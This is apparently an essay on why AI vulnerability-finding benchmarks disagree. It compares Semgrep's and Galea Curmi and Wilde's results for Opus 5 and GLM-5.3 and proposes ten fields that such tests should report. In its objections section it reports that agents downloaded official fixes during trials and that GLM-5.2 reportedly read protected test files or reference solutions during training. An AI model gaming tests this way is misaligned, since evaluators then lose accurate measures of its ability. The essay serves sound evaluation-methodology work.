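In August 2026, Semgrep reported an F1 score of 65.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 23.8% for GLM-5.3. In October, Galea Curmi and Wilde reported that GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 confirmed security flaws per run, compared with 76.5 for Opus 5. Each model led one test by a wide margin, and the two tests differ in nearly every respect that changed results in other comparisons.

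### Why Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 changed places

| | Semgrep, August | Georgian, October |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Missing access checks (IDORs) | Any; 25 of the 265 found concern logins or access rights |
| Code | Four open-source code bases | One gateway, in TypeScript |
| Prompt | Explains IDORs and how to look for them | Lists about 27 types of flaw |
| Choice of code | The model searches for itself | DeepSec picks about 150 files and supplies them in batches |
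| Harness | Not stated in August; in July, a minimal one for every model | Anthropic's agent software for Opus 5, mini-SWE-agent for GLM-5.3 |
| Answers | A fixed list | Open discovery, with proofs |
| Score | F1 | Number of confirmed flaws |
| Self-review | None described | Each model drops the reports it no longer believes |

The scoring method does not explain the reversal. Opus 5 would also have led Semgrep's test on a simple count, because it found 58.8% of the listed flaws and GLM-5.3 found 13.9%. GLM-5.3 would also have led Georgian's test on F1, with about 59% against about 43% for Opus 5. This assumes that the 265 confirmed flaws are the full list and that precision is one minus the false-report rate.

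Self-review doesn't explain it either, because it hurt GLM-5.3 more. GLM-5.3 threw away about 13% of the real defects it had found, while Opus 5 threw away 7%. Without this step, GLM-5.3's lead would probably have been about 56 flaws instead of about 45. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because GLM-5.3's worse run on Georgian's code found 115 flaws, while Opus 5's better run found 86. Semgrep's second set of August scores, 51.0% and 20.0%, is also in the same order as the first.

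That leaves the type of flaw, the choice of code, the agent program and the amount of work each model did. GLM-5.3 also found more ordinary bugs than Opus 5 (191 to 137.5 per run), so its advantage on Georgian's code was not limited to a few kinds of security flaw. This suggests a more general cause, such as how thoroughly each model read the files that DeepSec supplied.

The costs also suggest that GLM-5.3 may have stopped searching early in Semgrep's test. In Semgrep's second August post, a run cost $22.23 with Opus 5 and $5.70 with GLM-5.3. On Georgian's code, the two models cost almost the same, at roughly $103 and $105 per run. GLM-5.3's tokens are probably cheaper than Opus 5's. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. So GLM-5.3 probably did more work than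 Opus 5 on Georgian's code, where it received every batch of files and had to look at all of them.

A crossed test could separate these explanations. A tester would run both models in both agent programs, with and without DeepSec's choice of files, and with both the IDOR prompt and the general one. Running each of these 16 combinations five times would cost about $8,300 on Georgian's code and $1,100 on Semgrep's at the prices above, plus the cost of reviewing the reports. The tester would also have to score both code bases the same way, with one list of IDORs and one list of other flaws.

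If Opus 5 led on IDORs no matter how it received the code, and GLM-5.3 led on other flaws, the type of flaw would be the cause. If Opus 5's lead on IDORs disappeared when DeepSec supplied the files, its skill at searching would be the cause. If each model did much better in one of the agent programs, Georgian's choice of programs would explain part of the gap.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Comparisons of models disagree because testers measured different things, ran the models under different conditions, or got different results by chance, or because the models' relative performance really does vary by task.

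CyberGym-E2E scored the same runs in two ways. When it counted the repair of any flaw, Gemini 3 Pro came first, followed closely by GPT-5.2-Codex and then Claude Opus 4.5. When it counted only repairs that also fixed the listed flaw, the order reversed, with Opus at 7.6%, GPT at 6.5% and Gemini at 5.0%. The gaps are small, and a new set of tasks might produce either order. But random variation between runs cannot explain the reversal, because both rankings come from the same runs.

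The same benchmark tested two models in Claude Code with different budgets. With $2 per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 5.5% of tasks and the more expensive Opus 4.5 in 2.0%. With $10, Opus succeeded in 19.2% and Sonnet in 10.6%. A tester could therefore make either model come out ahead by choosing the budget.

In Georgian's test, chance is enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. GPT-5.5 found 91 flaws in its first run and 82 in its second, while GLM-5.3-Flash found 77 and then 110. Two testers who each ran both models once could have accurately reported opposite rankings.

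Some disagreements would remain even if testers removed all these causes. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym but scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at building attacks in ExploitBench. The models may not have run under identical conditions, but Z.ai had no reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness, so GLM-5.3 is probably much better at reproducing flaws than at exploiting them.

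A tester can check for these causes in three ways, starting with the cheapest. Scoring the same runs a second way costs almost nothing, repeating the runs costs a little more, and changing one condition at a time costs the most. A difference that remains after all three checks is probably a real difference between the models on that task. The reversal of Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 remains after the first two, so it comes from the conditions, a real difference between the tasks, or both.

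### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Semgrep has written several times that the harness matters more than the model. In late August it cited results for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, including Semgrep's own. But recall also varied by a factor of 5.7 between models without Semgrep's scaffolding, from 6.7% to 38.2%. The two ratios are too similar to support a general rule that the harness matters more.

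*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, offers a better method, which splits the variation in scores into four parts:

total variation = model + harness + interaction + repeated runs

The interaction is the part that arises because a harness suits some models better than others. Two of the security tests ran some of their models in several harness conditions: six models in Semgrep's July test and four of the 24 configurations in Georgian's. The published averages for those models allow this calculation, although they can't separate the effect of repeated runs from the other parts.

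| Test | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, July: six models, with a prompt only and in Semgrep's pipeline | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Georgian: four models, with a minimal prompt, an engineered prompt, and an engineered prompt plus call graph | 87% | 7% | 5% |

The same calculation leads to opposite conclusions because the testers chose different models and harnesses. Semgrep compared models of fairly similar ability, and its two harness conditions differed greatly because only the pipeline told the models where to look. Galea Curmi and Wilde included Gemma, a very weak model, and used DeepSec to choose the files in every condition. Without Gemma, the model's share in their test falls from 87% to 69%. A publisher can therefore get either answer by choosing which models and harnesses to include.

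Studies outside security disagree for similar reasons. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing one model's harness raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model raised it by 5.1 to 6.0. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks for AI agents, the range of scores across eight models was 5.2 times the range across four harnesses.

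*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the most careful of these studies, compares each change of harness with a repeat of the same run. It ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on software repair tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did running the same harness again. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

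Those three harnesses are well-developed general programs, but none of them finds an application's endpoints. Semgrep's pipeline does, and it raised F1 by an average of 20 points in July. The gains ranged from 6 points for Kimi K3 to 30 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and these differences reversed some rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Luna by 34.3% to 31.4% with only a prompt, but lost by 44.8% to 61.6% in the pipeline. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse model rankings within a benchmark.

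The value of scaffolding may decline as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for automated penetration testing, suggests that future models may do by themselves what scaffolding does for them now. Semgrep's July data do not show this decline yet. Its pipeline added 24 points to GPT-5.5's score and 23 to 30 points to the scores of the three newer GPT-5.6 models, though these figures come from Semgrep itself, which sells the pipeline.

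AI developers and security vendors both have a commercial interest in whether the model or the scaffolding gets credit for the results. Semgrep quotes Clint Gibler, who leads cyber work at OpenAI, as saying that AI developers promote the model and security vendors promote the scaffolding. He thinks the model, the prompt, the scaffolding and the spending all matter. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products, so they have an interest in promoting both the model and the scaffolding.

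The evidence supports a narrower claim than Semgrep's. Scaffolding that chooses which code to examine can matter more than the choice between leading models. Switching between good general harnesses usually matters less than switching from a weak model to a strong one. SWE-Test is an exception, because models that did well in Claude Code failed almost completely in the general harness Terminus 2. A tester should therefore try a harness on several models before using it to rank them.

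### Ten things to report

Most of these disagreements took a long time to explain because the publishers left out basic facts. Shi and colleagues, who made SWE-Test, want leaderboards to disclose the harness and the effort setting before they rank models. A useful report needs more than those two facts. The table lists ten, each with a case that shows why it matters and an invented example of an acceptable entry.

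| Field | Why it matters | Acceptable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | One checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10 | "Public version, 14 August 2026; normal safeguards; refused 2 of 400 requests" |
| Harness and prompt | GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code but lost to it in Terminus 2 | "Pydantic AI, version given; tools to search and read files; high effort; full prompt attached" |
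| Amount of code shown | Five models named the flawed function in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and 67 of 80 on single functions | "Whole repository; the model chose what to read" |
| Language and type of flaw | GLM-5.3 came near the top on memory flaws in C and C++ and near the bottom on missing access checks | "Python and TypeScript; IDORs only" |
| Origin of the ground truth | Endor Labs built its list partly from its own scanner's findings | "119 flaws, listed by two outside reviewers before the first run" |
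| Raw counts | Endor Labs' scanner found 192 real flaws but also raised about 192 false alarms | "Run 2: 17 true, 8 false, 3 unresolved; 102 listed flaws missed" |
| Runs and intervals | GLM-5.3-Flash found 77 flaws in one run and 110 in the next | "Five runs: 15, 17, 17, 19 and 20 flaws; 95% interval for the average, 15.2 to 20.0" |
| Spending | Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working crash in 39.7% of tasks with $10 for each, and in 66.3% with no cap on cost | "Average of $18 per run; limit of $25, reached once" |
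| A common reference harness and the best one available | Opus 4.8 beat Luna with only a prompt but lost to it in Semgrep's pipeline | "Reference harness: 17.6 flaws on average; best harness tried: 41" |
| Funding and judges | Endor Labs' staff judged 63 findings that only their own product had reported | "Paid for by the vendor; two outside reviewers, who did not know which tool had filed each report" |

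The raw counts let readers calculate precision, recall, F1, F3 or any other score they prefer. Unresolved reports need a separate count because testers treat them differently.

The interval in the example covers only the variation between runs, not the choice of flaws.

### One vendor's test, filled in

Semgrep's July comparison of Kimi K3 with six other models is a good test of these fields because Semgrep explained its method more fully than most vendors do.

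| Field | What Semgrep reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Model names; nothing about refusals in the test | Partly filled |
| Harness and prompt | Pydantic AI and a summary of the prompt; no effort settings for the individual results | Partly filled |
| Amount of code shown | Whole repositories, which the model explored | Filled |
| Language and type of flaw | IDORs; no languages | Partly filled |
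| Origin of the ground truth | – | **Blank** |
| Raw counts | Precision and recall only | **Blank** |
| Runs and intervals | – | **Blank** |
| Spending | – | **Blank** |
| Reference harness and best one available | Six models in both the minimal harness and Semgrep's pipeline | Filled |
| Funding and judges | Semgrep ran the test, scored it with fixed rules, and entered its own pipeline | Filled |

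Semgrep doesn't report the number of runs, so readers can't check its claim that Kimi K3's F1 was "within noise" of two other models' scores. In the prompt-only results, Semgrep gives precision and recall to two decimal places for five models and to three for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This suggests that it combined results from separate batches, which may have had different numbers of runs.

Semgrep could have filled most of the blanks with little effort. In its August posts, it gave the cost of each real flaw found and the size of the list, and said that people had reviewed every label. In late August it advised buyers to ask vendors for recall "and its denominator", meaning the number of real flaws in the test, which its own July post had left out.

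Galea Curmi and Wilde would fill nearly all ten fields. The main gaps are that they did not use the same agent program for all 24 configurations and did not give intervals around the averages. They acknowledge the first gap and partly make up for the second by publishing the result of each run.

### Objections

Most of the fields would cost even a small company nothing, because the tester already knows the answers, and "one run, no interval" would be an acceptable entry. Reliable rankings are more expensive because they need more tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of about 12 points only half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so if results vary as much in vulnerability finding as in software repair, a list of 119 flaws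 could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more (5 × √(445/119) ≈ 9.7). A vendor that can't afford a longer list can still warn readers not to rank models whose scores are closer than that.

Publishing more detail could also leak the answers into future training data, but none of the ten fields requires the location of a flaw, and models can find published answers anyway. When Liu and Han first gave their agents web access, the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. According to Semgrep, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 sometimes read protected test files or downloaded reference solutions during training.

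Keeping test tasks secret protects against contamination better than reporting results vaguely. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software engineering benchmark, but about the same on its cyber tasks. Contamination of the cyber tasks could explain this, but GLM-5.2 could also really be closer to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills than in software engineering.

Unrepaired flaws are a more serious problem, because details could help attackers. Galea Curmi and Wilde withheld the name of the code base, the file paths and the proofs, but published their counts, costs and prompts. A tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full list of findings, which is a short code computed from the list that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the maintainers had repaired the flaws, the tester could release the list, and readers could confirm that it was unchanged by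 checking it against the hash.

Developers might tune their models to a common reference harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when run in another. This risk is the main reason to also report results from the best available harness, since a model that leads only in the reference harness may have been tuned to it. Testers could also change the reference harness every year, or use two.

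The reference harness should be simple and open, so that anyone can run it. Mini-SWE-agent is a reasonable candidate. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran most of their models in it, and Liu and Han found that it differed from Claude Code by an average of only 0.2 points across four models. But Liu and Han's comparison used software repair tasks, and nobody has published a similar one for finding vulnerabilities. Testers also have to connect each harness to the benchmark properly. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

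Finally, two tests can be fully reported and still not be comparable. If Semgrep and Georgian both filled in every field, their tests would still rank Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 in opposite orders. Readers could see which differences between the tests might be responsible, but only shared runs could show which one was. If every tester also ran one agreed model in the reference harness on one agreed code base, readers could see whether two testers got the same result under the same conditions.

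Governments have already done something like this. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two cyber benchmarks. They first agreed on common settings, including 10 attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to check that their set-ups were consistent.

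### What a buyer needs and what a policymaker needs

A company choosing a scanner should look first at the programming language and type of flaw tested, the raw counts and the amount spent on the test. It needs results for the version it can buy, with the normal safeguards on. Results from the reference harness are of little use to a buyer who will never run it, and results from the best available harness matter only if that harness is for sale.

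A policymaker judging risk needs to know the best result a capable attacker could get, so the most important fields are the safeguards, the best available harness, the spending and the number of attempts. False alarms and the origin of the ground truth matter less, because a successful attack proves that the vulnerability is real. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, CAISI and AISI turned off the system-level safeguards on the US models. They also reported the token limit and number of attempts for their simulated network, and 95% intervals for their exploit benchmark.

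Published tests usually understate what a capable attacker could do. UK AISI says its results for open-weight models are probably slightly too low because it did not adapt its set-up to them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, illustrates how small shortfalls compound. If nine aspects of a test each bring out 95% of a model's ability, and their effects multiply, the test shows only 63% of it (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). At 90% each, it shows 39%. The real loss may be smaller, because a good setting for one aspect can make up for a poor one for another.

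More attempts help too. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task in CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues gave it a summary of the attempt and an explanation of what went wrong, then let it start again. Its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. Attackers could do much the same by testing failed attacks on a private copy of the software. They could also combine several models, which together found far more flaws in Georgian's test than any single model.

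A policymaker should therefore treat the best published result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Semgrep's 13.9% recall for GLM-5.3 is useful to a company that plans to give the model only a prompt and a repository. It is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, because Semgrep has not published a result for GLM-5.3 in Semgrep's own pipeline. In Georgian's test, GLM-5.3 found more security flaws than any other model when DeepSec chose the files.
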